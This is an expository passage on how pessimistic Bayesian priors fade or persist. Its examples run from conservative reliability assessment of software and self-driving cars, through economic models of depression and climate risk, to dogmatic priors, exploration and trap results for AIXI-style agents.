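Their method became known as conservative Bayesian inference. An expert states only one or two beliefs, such as 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that produces the highest expected failure probability given the test record. Before any testing, this worst prior puts 99 percent on exactly 0.0005 and 1 percent on certain failure, for an expected failure probability of about 0.0105. One successful demand rules out certain failure, so the worst prior then puts its 1 percent on an intermediate failure probability, high enough to be alarming but low enough that the tests could plausibly have missed it. After 50 safe demands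 the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000573, and after 1,000 it is 0.000504.

The estimated hazard never falls below 0.0005, because the expert hasn't said how the 99 percent probability is spread below that figure, and the worst prior puts all of it at 0.0005 itself. Bishop and his co-authors think a real expert would find this too pessimistic after a long safe record. They propose letting the expert give some probability to a hazard of exactly zero, because the designers of a simple system sometimes get it completely right.

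Suppose the expert gives zero hazard a probability of one half and says nothing else. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst way to distribute the other half is to concentrate it on a single hazard, $z$. After $n$ safe demands the expected hazard is then

$$E_n(z)=\frac{z(1-z)^n}{1+(1-z)^n}.$$

This is small when $z$ is small, because the feared hazard is mild, and small when $z$ is large, because the record has nearly ruled it out. To find the peak for large $n$, write $z=c/n$, so that $(1-z)^n\approx e^{-c}$ and

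$$E_n\approx\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{c}{1+e^{c}}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(c-1)e^{c}=1$, so $c\approx1.28$. At that point $c/(1+e^c)$ equals $c-1$, so the worst-case expected hazard is about $0.28/n$. After 1,000 safe demands it is 0.00028, which comes from a 22 percent chance of a hazard of 0.00128. After 10,000 safe demands the chance is still 22 percent, but the hazard is ten times smaller.

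So even an assessor who picks the most pessimistic prior available at every stage must become less pessimistic in proportion to the amount of safe experience. Lowering the initial probability of zero hazard does little to preserve the pessimism. The same calculation gives about $2.6/n$ if that probability is 1 percent and $10.5/n$ if it is one in a million.

No single prior produces the whole $0.28/n$ curve. The sum of $0.28/n$ over all $n$ is infinite, but the expected hazards from a prior with half its weight on zero hazard can sum to at most 0.69. If the robot kept the prior that is worst after 1,000 demands, its expected hazard after 10,000 would be about four in a billion, not 28 in a million. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, stress that nobody can adopt the worst prior in advance, since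 it depends on what the software does later. They claim only that a reasonable assessor could have held it, so the resulting doubts are legitimate.

### Priors that look pessimistic and are not

A designer who tries to make caution last by making the feared hazard as large as possible will make it fade faster. Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who gives some weight to zero hazard and spreads the rest uniformly from 0 to 1, so that a faulty system fails half the time on average. They call the caution of this prior "deceptive". With half the weight on zero, its expected hazard after $n$ safe demands is $1/(n+2)^2$. After 1,000 demands that is about one in a million, 280 times lower than the highest value possible for a prior with the same weight on zero.

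The next table shows how long it takes, under several priors, for the expected hazard to fall below one in a million. A robot that maximises expected reward would start work at that point if a fire lost it a million times the reward from one shift.

| Prior | Safe exposures needed |
|---|---|
| Even odds of a 1% hazard or none | about 920 |
| Half on zero, half uniform | about 1,000 |
| Half on zero, worst case for the rest | about 280,000 |
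| Beta(1,9) | about 1 million |
| Beta(10,90) | about 10 million |

Beta(1,9) is more cautious here than the worst case, though it looks mild, because it puts no weight on a hazard of exactly zero. Among the three priors that put half their weight on zero, caution lasts longest under the worst case, because the hazard behind that caution is tiny, about five in a million, and takes a lot of safe experience to rule out.

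The worst prior also depends on the question, and Salako and Muhammad (2025) conclude in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that this kind of conservatism is relative. They ask how many demands software must handle safely to justify 99 percent confidence that it will survive the next 46. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then consider all priors that give the same weight as the uniform prior to each of three ranges of failure probability, and take the worst one. In one version the requirement rises to 46,861, about ten times as many, because they no longer assume that the prior is smooth.

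### Self-driving cars

Autonomous vehicles have become the main testing ground for these methods. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 100 million miles, so a vehicle must cover a very long distance without a death before its record is strong evidence of safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends conservative Bayesian inference to road tests with few or no accidents, where the choice of prior strongly affects the conclusion. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) compares the mileage that different methods require. Classical statistics requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle is as safe as the average driver. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million, but only if the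 assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than the average driver.

They propose asking how much longer a fleet can run before the worst-case chance of an accident becomes unacceptable. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars have no dangerous design fault, and wants 95 percent confidence of no accident, the fleet is allowed additional driving equal to about five times what it has already done. A fleet that grows at a constant rate uses up that allowance faster, so one safe year covers it for only about another year and a half. The allowance keeps growing as long as nothing goes wrong, so the operator can expand the fleet in steps, which would be impossible if the assessor's pessimism never faded.

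The worst-case risk of a new design can be much higher than the rate it was certified to meet. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) supposed that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, and that the other 10 percent have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new model would then face an accident risk of about one in a thousand. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) works through a case in which the assessor is 80 percent sure that the accident rate is below one in 100,000. It takes 1,000 safe missions to bring the worst-case risk down to one in 10,000, and being 80 percent sure of an even lower rate would not reduce the early risk.

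Safe experience counts for less when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the new season is no more dangerous, 1,000 safe winter scenarios reduce the need for summer testing by only about 120. Further winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the 10 percent doubt about whether summer is worse.

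The assumption most likely to fail is that exposures are independent. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper examines a safety monitor that must repeatedly decide whether to let a car's planned manoeuvre go ahead. If the assessor is certain that the decisions are independent, the worst-case confidence in the monitor keeps rising with each safe one. If the assessor has any doubt about this, that confidence rises at first and then falls, eventually to zero, because failures may come in clusters. A monitor that fails only in fog can work perfectly through months of clear weather, and a very long safe run may suggest that there has been little fog. Those months contain many decisions but hardly any exposures to the conditions in which the monitor could fail. This is a worst-case result, and an assessor with a definite prior over weather patterns need not reach the same conclusion. Still, it shows that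 pessimism can return under continued safe use, even before accounting for the fact that only surviving agents can count their safe days.

### Slowing the fade on purpose

A designer can keep the robot cautious for longer in several ways. Multiplying both Beta parameters by ten makes the fear fade ten times more slowly. Raising the starting odds that a fixed hazard exists adds a delay that grows only logarithmically with those odds. Making the hazard rarer delays the fade in proportion, but a robot that fears a one-in-a-million fire is hardly more careful than one that fears nothing.

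Suppose a supervisor stands by with an extinguisher until the robot's expected hazard falls to 1 percent, and the battery's true fire rate is 2 percent per shift. A robot that starts from Beta(1,9) has a 16 percent chance of getting through its 90 supervised shifts without a fire and then being left alone with a dangerous battery. A robot that starts from Beta(10,90) needs 900 supervised shifts, and its chance is about one in 80 million. If the battery is harmless, the stronger prior requires 810 extra supervised shifts.

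A stronger prior also makes the robot slower to notice danger. If five of the first ten shifts end in a fire, the robot with the weaker prior raises its estimate from 10 to 30 percent. The robot with the stronger prior raises its estimate only to about 14 percent, because its imaginary record of 90 safe shifts also offsets the fires. A designer who wants slow reassurance and quick alarm can't get both by strengthening a Beta prior. Assigning some prior probability to zero hazard does produce a quick alarm, since a single failure refutes that hypothesis. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because engineers would normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after such a failure anyway.

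Another option is to limit how much experience the robot may count. If it starts from Beta(1,9) and uses only its latest 1,000 shifts, its expected hazard can never fall below $1/1010$, or about 0.1 percent. This makes sense if batteries age or the warehouse changes, because old shifts are then poor evidence about the next one. If nothing changes, the robot discards good evidence, and its estimate after a century of safe shifts will be no lower than after the first 1,000.

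A minimum hazard written into the prior has the same effect. Whether that minimum is tolerable depends on the stakes. If it is 0.1 percent, a robot that maximises expected reward will work when the loss from a fire is 500 times the value of a shift, but will refuse when the loss is 2,000 times that value. In the second case, no safe record could change its decision, even one supplied by other robots. Strigini and Povyakalo call deliberate pessimism "a two-edged sword" because it prevents dangerous errors but can make the prediction useless.

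## Investors after the Great Depression and the limits of learning about disasters

The warehouse robot met its hazard on every shift, but a country can go two generations without a depression, and people learn little in the calm years about how bad the next one would be. Economists have worked out how long a fear of disaster can last under these conditions, and they have found a case in which no amount of calm removes its effect on decisions.

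### Fear of another depression

American shares have historically returned far more than safe bonds, and this gap, called the equity premium, is larger than ordinary dislike of risk seems to justify. Cogley and Sargent (2008), in *The market price of risk and the equity premium*, explain it with a pessimistic prior. They build on Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's suggestion that the Great Depression left people afraid of economic instability. Investors who overestimate the chance of another depression will demand a high return on shares even if they dislike risk only moderately.

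The model has one representative consumer, who stands for everybody. Consumption $C_t$ grows each year by

$$\Delta\ln C_t=\mu(S_t)+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the economy (good or depressed), $\mu(S_t)$ is the average growth in that state, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Each state has a fixed probability of lasting another year. The consumer doesn't know these two probabilities and learns them by Bayes' rule. Ellison (2006), in *Discussion of "The Market Price of Risk and the Equity Premium"*, compares estimates from American data with what the consumer believes in 1935. The last three rows below follow from the first four.

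| | Estimated from 1890–1994 | Believed in 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a good year | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Growth in a depressed year | −6.8% | −6.8% |
| Chance that a good year follows a good year | 97.8% | 77.5% |
| Chance that a depressed year follows a depressed year | 51.5% | 93.2% |
| Average length of a good spell | 45 years | 4.4 years |
| Average length of a depression | 2.1 years | 14.7 years |
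| Long-run average growth | 1.9% | −4.7% |

Cogley and Sargent set this prior with a robustness calculation. Roughly, they distort the estimated process in the direction that hurts the consumer most, but keep the distortion small enough that the two processes would be hard to tell apart with limited data. Ellison points out that the modeler is still free to choose how firmly the consumer holds the prior.

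The consumer starts to believe that shares have long-run value only in about 1962. The equity premium is still high in 2006, 71 years after the starting date. According to Ellison, the delay arises mainly because the consumer learns about the two probabilities separately. By 2006 the consumer has almost stopped fearing that a depression will occur, but still fears how long one would last nearly as much as in 1935.

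Suppose the prior on each probability carries as much weight as ten years of data, and 70 good years follow. The probability the consumer assigns to a depression starting next year falls from 22.5 to 2.8 percent, close to the estimated 2.2 percent. But the probability the consumer assigns to a depression continuing from one year to the next stays at 93.2 percent, because good years provide no evidence about it. The consumer still expects a typical depression to destroy nearly two thirds of consumption, while the estimated process implies about 13 percent.

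Learning resumes when a depression comes, and in Cogley and Sargent's model it eventually erases the pessimism. This may take a long time because only about 4 percent of years are depressed under the estimated process. Collecting ten years of evidence about how depressions continue would take about 230 years.

Ellison doubts that the two probabilities are independent. If the same economic policies determine how often depressions start and how long they last, a long calm is evidence about both. The model also doesn't let the consumer store goods. A real pessimist in 1935 would have saved heavily, which would have smoothed consumption and reduced the equity premium. The premium also has rival explanations, including taxes and the fact that economists mostly study stock markets that survived. So the model shows that a Bayesian could have stayed afraid for 70 years, but it is only indirect evidence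 that investors did.

### One crisis in a short record

Cogley and Sargent's consumer is frightened from the start. In *The Tail That Wags the Economy*, Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2020) study people who start out calm and learn fear from a crisis. These people have no fixed idea of how shocks to the economy are distributed. Each year they re-estimate the whole distribution from every shock $x_i$ on record:

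$$\hat g_n(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Omega(x-x_i).$$

Here $\Omega$ is a narrow bell curve, so the estimate is a smoothed histogram. The shocks are changes in the quality of American capital, measured from data since 1950. Before 2008 the record contained nothing like the financial crisis, so people gave such an event almost no probability. The shocks of 2008 and 2009 added a visible hump to the bad tail of the estimate.

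The hump lasts because so few observations fall near it. Two crisis years in a 60-year record have a combined weight of 3.3 percent. That weight falls to 2.2 percent after 30 calm years and halves after 60. An ordinary recession changes beliefs much less, since the record already contains many like it.

Kozlowski and colleagues also simulated many 30-year futures and found that the average estimate for 2039 was almost identical to the one for 2009. This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because they drew the future shocks from the 2009 estimate, so crises kept recurring at about the rate people feared. Any Bayesian expects her future beliefs to match her current ones on average, even if her fear will in fact fade. When they drew the shocks from the calmer 2007 estimate instead, the hump was very persistent but not permanent.

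In 2014, American output per person was still about 12 percent below its earlier trend, and Kozlowski and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to this lasting fear. Option prices offer some support, since an index of how much investors worry about large falls in share prices stayed high after the crisis. Adding earlier crises to the record makes the fear only modestly less persistent.

### Weitzman's Dismal Theorem

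In these two models, enough of the right evidence restores people's confidence. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes a case where evidence keeps lowering the probability of disaster but the expected loss remains infinite.

Let $C$ be consumption two centuries from now as a multiple of today's, after subtracting climate damage, and let $Y=\ln C$. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures aversion to risk. With $\eta=2$, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. The amount people should give up today to provide one sure extra unit in the future is then proportional to expected marginal utility,

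$$\mathbb{E}[C^{-\eta}]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\eta y}f(y)\,dy,$$

where $f$ is their forecast of $Y$.

Suppose first that $Y$ follows a normal distribution and people know its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The integral then equals $\exp(-\eta\mu+\tfrac12\eta^2s^2)$, which is finite because the normal curve falls so fast that terrible outcomes contribute almost nothing.

Now suppose that people don't know $s$ and have to infer it from $n$ observations, starting from a prior proportional to $s^{-k}$. Their forecast averages normal curves of every width, weighted by the posterior. The result is a Student-t distribution,

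$$f(y)\propto\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{n v_n}\right)^{-(n+k)/2},$$

where $v_n$ is the sample variance. With plenty of data this looks almost exactly like a normal curve. Far from the centre, however, it falls only as the power $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, because the data never quite rule out a very large $s$. Such a distribution has fat tails.

As $y$ goes to minus infinity, $e^{-\eta y}$ grows exponentially, which eventually outweighs any power-law decay. More data make the decay steeper, but the integral is still infinite for every finite $n$.

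The infinity comes from outcomes in which consumption almost vanishes. With $\eta=2$ and $n+k=100$, worse outcomes contribute less and less until consumption has fallen to about $e^{-50}$ of today's level, and beyond that point their contributions grow. If the world now consumes $100 trillion a year, that level is two millionths of a cent a year for everyone on Earth combined.

Weitzman knows that such outcomes are meaningless, so he sets a floor $D$ under consumption, below which civilisation is dead. The floor depends on a parameter $\lambda$, the value of avoiding that death, which is analogous to the value economists put on a human life. With $\eta=2$, $\lambda=100$ gives a floor of about 1 percent of today's consumption, and $\lambda=1{,}000$ gives about 0.1 percent. Under the Dismal Theorem, for any fixed amount of data, expected marginal utility grows without limit as $\lambda$ does.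 The theorem holds for a wide range of distributions besides the normal.

For any *fixed* $\lambda$, however, expected marginal utility converges to its true value as data accumulate. The amount of data needed depends on $\lambda$, which nobody knows. In one of Weitzman's examples, people with $\lambda=1{,}000$ would give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of extinction.

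In the climate case, the uncertain scale is roughly how much warming follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman averages 22 studies, adds an allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases, and puts the chance of warming above 10°C at about 5 percent and above 20°C at about 1 percent. The planet has never gone through such a change, so people have to rely on their prior for the extremes.

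### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and he extended the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, but real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

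Fat tails in the level of consumption aren't enough to make expected marginal utility infinite either. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to $c^k$, it is finite whenever $\eta<k+1$. Weitzman gets infinite expected marginal utility at any positive $\eta$ because he puts the fat tail on the *logarithm* of consumption, which makes near-zero consumption much more likely.

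To measure how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The fitted exponent was 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Taking $k=3$, he concluded that the theorem would apply only if $\eta$ were at least 4, which is more than people normally show. But the fitted exponents describe the chance of a fall of *at least* a given size, so $\eta$ only has to exceed the exponent itself. For falls of more than 70 percent, that exponent is 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, which puts it less than one standard error above the value of 2 that Weitzman uses for $\eta$.

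Nordhaus also argues from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data that warming per doubling of carbon dioxide can't exceed about 12°C, and a firm ceiling removes the infinity. Weitzman replies that even if warming has a ceiling, the harm it could do is limited only by the value of civilisation.

Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argues that unbounded marginal utility "makes little sense". If marginal utility is bounded, its expected value is finite even when the tail is fat. A thin-tailed forecast can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one, because the fat-tailed forecast may put less probability on outcomes that are very bad but not extreme, and the bound keeps the most extreme outcomes from offsetting this.

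Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, defends the idea more than the mathematics. Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so rejecting it for extreme cases suggests that his own results depend on an assumption nobody can check. That is a fair point about climate policy, where the right bound is unknown. But in making it, Weitzman concedes that the infinity depends on how people value extreme losses, which climate data can't settle.

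### When rewards have a bound

The infinity cannot arise for an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, provided it discounts the future. Scale its total discounted reward to lie between 0 and 1 as well. Let $p_n$ be its probability, after $n$ safe exposures, that an action leads to catastrophe. If the action is worth $V_{\text{safe}}$ without a catastrophe and $V_{\text{cat}}$ with one, its expected value is

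$$V=(1-p_n)V_{\text{safe}}+p_nV_{\text{cat}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad V_{\text{safe}}-V=p_n(V_{\text{safe}}-V_{\text{cat}})\le p_n.$$

The fear can lower the action's value by at most $p_n$, however fat the tail, so its influence disappears as $p_n$ goes to zero. Suppose acting is worth 0.51 if all goes well and refusing is worth 0.50. The agent will act once $p_n$ is below about 2 percent, even if catastrophe means zero reward forever.

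Without discounting, the stakes would again be unbounded, because a catastrophe could eliminate an unlimited number of future rewards. An agent that discounts by one part in a million per step can lose at most about a million steps' worth of reward. A possible loss of that size may keep it cautious for a long time, but not forever if $p_n$ keeps falling towards zero.

Rare evidence and unbounded stakes can therefore each make pessimism last, but they have different remedies. Cogley and Sargent's consumer needs to see some short depressions to become less pessimistic. In Weitzman's case, no finite record is enough, but a known minimum level of consumption makes the expected loss finite at once. Large but bounded stakes only prolong the caution, and the shape of the prior determines by how much, as it did for the robot's battery fires.

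## An agent that never tests its fear: the dogmatic prior

Fear can also last when the stakes are bounded and evidence is easy to get, if the agent never takes the action that would provide it. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between an action that always pays 0.5 and one that pays 0 if it is deadly and 1 otherwise. If the agent thinks the second action is 60 percent likely to be deadly and compares only expected payoffs, it takes the first, because the second has an expected payoff of 0.4. Like the robot that keeps off the ramp, it learns nothing about the action it avoids, so the probability stays at 60 percent and the choice never changes.

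This agent ignores the value of information. A more far-sighted one would consider what it could learn from a single try, but whether that changes its choice depends on what "deadly" means. Suppose a bad outcome costs only one step's payoff, after which the agent can return to the first action. If it values a reward one step later at $\gamma$ times a reward now, and gives the bad outcome probability $p$, then a try is worthwhile whenever

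$$(1-p)+p\,\frac{\gamma}{2}>\frac12,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<\frac{1}{2-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent will test the action unless it is more than 99 percent sure that the action is bad. If a bad outcome instead means zero reward forever, the agent will test only if $p<0.5$, whatever the value of $\gamma$. An agent that is 60 percent sure the action is bad will then refuse to test it, however patient it is, and this is the right choice given its beliefs.

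### Incomplete learning and the hot stove effect

Economists met this problem in the theory of pricing. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can learn only by charging different prices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) explains that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn how demand depends on price. Andrew McLennan, an economist writing after Rothschild, called this outcome "incomplete learning".

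In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, a customer buys at price $p$ with probability $1.4-0.9p$ under one hypothesis and $0.8-0.3p$ under the other. At a price of 1, both hypotheses give a 50 percent chance of a sale. Suppose the seller gives the second hypothesis a probability of two thirds and always charges the price that maximises expected revenue from the next customer. That price is 1, so neither a sale nor a refusal favours either hypothesis, and the seller's belief stays at two thirds however many customers come. The best price is about 0.78 under the first hypothesis and 1.33 under the second, so the seller permanently loses 8 percent of the achievable revenue if the first is true and 6 percent if the second is. A seller who avoids the uninformative price learns the truth exponentially fast.

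Pessimism can also arise in a learner that starts without any. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. Suppose a hundred people each try a restaurant that serves a good meal half the time. The fifty who get a good meal come back and find out that the place is unreliable, but the fifty who get a bad one never return and go on thinking it is bad. Experience therefore corrects only the opinions that were too high. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who still choose an option they dislike, but less often.

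### AIXI and its prior

The seller considers two hypotheses. The standard model of a learner that considers every possible hypothesis is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its prior covers all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate. It gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$, so simpler environments count for more. AIXI combines these environments' forecasts into a weighted average, $\xi$, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under $\xi$. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to study what a Bayesian agent could achieve with unlimited computing power.

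The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many such "universal" priors. For pure prediction the choice makes little difference, because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such bound holds for an agent that acts.

### How the dogmatic prior works

Leike and Hutter start from any computable policy $\pi$, which can be as pointless as standing still. They then define an environment $\nu_\pi$ that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do. At the first departure from $\pi$, the reward drops to zero and stays there forever. The dogmatic prior is a new mixture that favours this environment:

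$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu_\pi+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. (The weights add up to less than one, which the theory permits, and only their ratio matters here.) The new prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it has not ruled out the truth.

Let $h$ be a history in which the agent has always followed $\pi$. Since $\nu_\pi$ copies $\xi$ on such histories, $\nu_\pi(h)=\xi(h)$, and by Bayes' rule the posterior weight of $\nu_\pi$ is

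$$\frac{\frac12\nu_\pi(h)}{\frac12\nu_\pi(h)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 99.01 percent at the start and stays there even after a billion steps. By then, the agent accurately forecasts what will happen if it keeps following $\pi$, as the merging theorems guarantee, but it has seen no evidence about what would happen if it stopped.

The agent compares following $\pi$ with departing from it. Following $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu_\pi$ and $\xi$, which we can write as $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, on a scale where 1 is the highest possible reward forever. Departing is worth nothing under $\nu_\pi$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most

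$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

Leike and Hutter's theorem follows: whenever $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)>\varepsilon$, the agent's only optimal action is the one that $\pi$ prescribes. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent obeys $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 1 percent of the maximum reward from doing so. Below that level it may depart if the alternative is good enough. For example, if it expects only 0.5 percent of the maximum from following $\pi$, it will depart when the alternative's value under $\xi$ is above about 50.5 percent of the maximum, because a roughly 1 percent chance of getting that much is worth more than 0.5 percent.

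Such a prior can make a perfect Bayesian agent perform very badly. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, an agent whose prior is dogmatic about $\pi$ will also get a third of them right, fewer than by tossing a coin. In a choice among slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent at any machine that sometimes pays. Leike and Hutter note an exception for environments where every mistake is recoverable, provided the agent looks further and further ahead over time. This matches the two-action example, where a patient agent tests almost any fear that isn't about a trap.

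### A simulation of the dogmatic prior

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) reports experiments with small approximations of AIXI and related agents in mazes of square tiles, but all the agents started with uniform priors. The accompanying thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), tested a dogmatic prior. The agent started in a corner and believed with high probability, though not with certainty, that the neighbouring squares were traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap, but only 1 point per step by waiting. The maze contained no traps, yet the agent stayed in its corner for the whole simulation and never collected a positive reward.

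The thesis's standard maze has a dispenser that pays 100 points three times in four, or 75 per step on average. An agent that expected to reach it right after a safe move would stay put only if it were more than 95 percent sure of a trap. But these agents usually plan only six steps ahead, so a distant dispenser has little effect on their choice, and a weaker fear can be enough to keep them still. The programmers chose the prior to produce this behaviour, so the simulation illustrates the theorem in a small world but doesn't test it independently.

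### What ends the fear

One departure from $\pi$ that the agent survives is enough to remove the built-in pessimism. The environment $\nu_\pi$ predicts a blank observation and zero reward at every step after a departure, so any other observation or reward refutes it, and its 99 percent weight passes to $\xi$. Even an accidental departure works, such as when a glitch makes the agent take the wrong action, provided the agent records what it actually did.

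A milder fear would survive more tests. If each departure were fatal only one time in ten, an agent that started with odds of 100 to 1 that the danger was real would still think it more likely than not after 43 safe departures. But that agent would depart whenever a single departure offered a gain of more than about 11 percent. To keep the agent from ever testing the fear, a designer has to make the fear so extreme that one safe departure would be enough to remove it.

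Designers can also force the agent to explore. An agent that departs from $\pi$ at random on one step in a thousand has a 99 percent chance of departing within about 4,600 steps. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed, instead explores whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold that falls towards zero over time. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$, it expects to gain about 0.08 bits from finding out whether departure is fatal. This figure stays the same while the agent follows $\pi$, because its belief doesn't change, so the threshold eventually falls below it and the agent departs.

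An agent using Thompson sampling eventually departs from $\pi$ by chance. It draws one environment at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior, about one draw in 101 will come from $\xi$. The rest will be $\nu_\pi$, and the agent will obey $\pi$. Sooner or later, the best policy for an environment drawn from $\xi$ will depart from $\pi$. Leike proves that an agent using Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal whatever weights its prior gives to the environments, as long as the true one has some weight. This guarantee covers only the long run. In Aslanides and colleagues' mazes, Thompson sampling usually did worse than the plain Bayesian agent, partly because it would pick one possible location for the dispenser and wait there for a whole planning period.

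All of these methods remove a false fear by having the agent do what it fears, which destroys the agent if the fear is correct.

### Why guaranteed optimality leads to destruction

No method of exploration can avoid this danger and also guarantee asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, because an agent with that guarantee must keep trying everything. Cohen and colleagues prove this by reversing the logic of the dogmatic prior. Suppose that an agent with this guarantee tries some behaviour exactly ten times and never again, although it keeps having the opportunity. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the eleventh try, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, and the agent's history is equally consistent with both. If the agent were in the second environment, refusing to try again would forfeit the maximum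 reward forever and break the guarantee. The agent must therefore make the eleventh try and, by the same argument, the twelfth and every one after it.

The proof requires the assumption that the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had already secured it would lose nothing by no longer trying everything. Cohen and colleagues add that the asymptotically optimal agents researchers have designed so far, including BayesExp and Thompson sampling, keep trying everything even without this assumption.

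If an agent keeps trying a behaviour that has at least a chance $\delta$ of destroying it each time, it will eventually be destroyed with probability 1, because its probability of surviving $k$ separate tries is at most $(1-\delta)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows. With $\delta$ at one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 tries is at most about one in 22,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to try the behaviour, which is the "incapacitated" half of the theorem. A similar result holds for agents whose performance only has to approach the optimum on average, as long as the opportunities keep coming at a steady frequency.

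One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. He thought flying was unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

The alternative is to let the agent leave some questions open. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which a Bayesian agent does so with no dogmatic prior and no traps. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50 percent chance that this step never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the very start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance it assigns to the action ever giving a reward falls to one in 103, and another try is no longer worth the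 lost reward. If the change comes at step 101, the agent will get half the reward it could have for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues say AIXI may also decide at some point that exploring further isn't worth the risk, and they call this "reasonable behavior".

They also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee consults the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor while consulting less and less. But it gives up the guarantee of optimality, and it is only as safe as the mentor's exploration.

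### Defect or safeguard

Leike and Hutter consider the persistence of the fear a defect. They call the programming languages behind such priors "unnatural" and hope that someone will find a principled way to exclude them. One idea is to require that a language and some standard language can each simulate the other with only a short translation program. The dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$ does well by this measure, since running the standard language on the dogmatic one takes only seven extra bits. In the other direction, the length of the translation depends partly on how complicated $\pi$ is, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. The requirement also leaves open which language should be the standard.

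A safety designer might want what Leike and Hutter complain of. If people trust the policy $\pi$, the dogmatic prior gives a Bayesian agent a reason to stick to it that no amount of uneventful experience on $\pi$ can weaken. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses a related construction as a safety device. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from one in a hundred to one in a trillion makes the fear much stronger but raises the seven bits to only 40.

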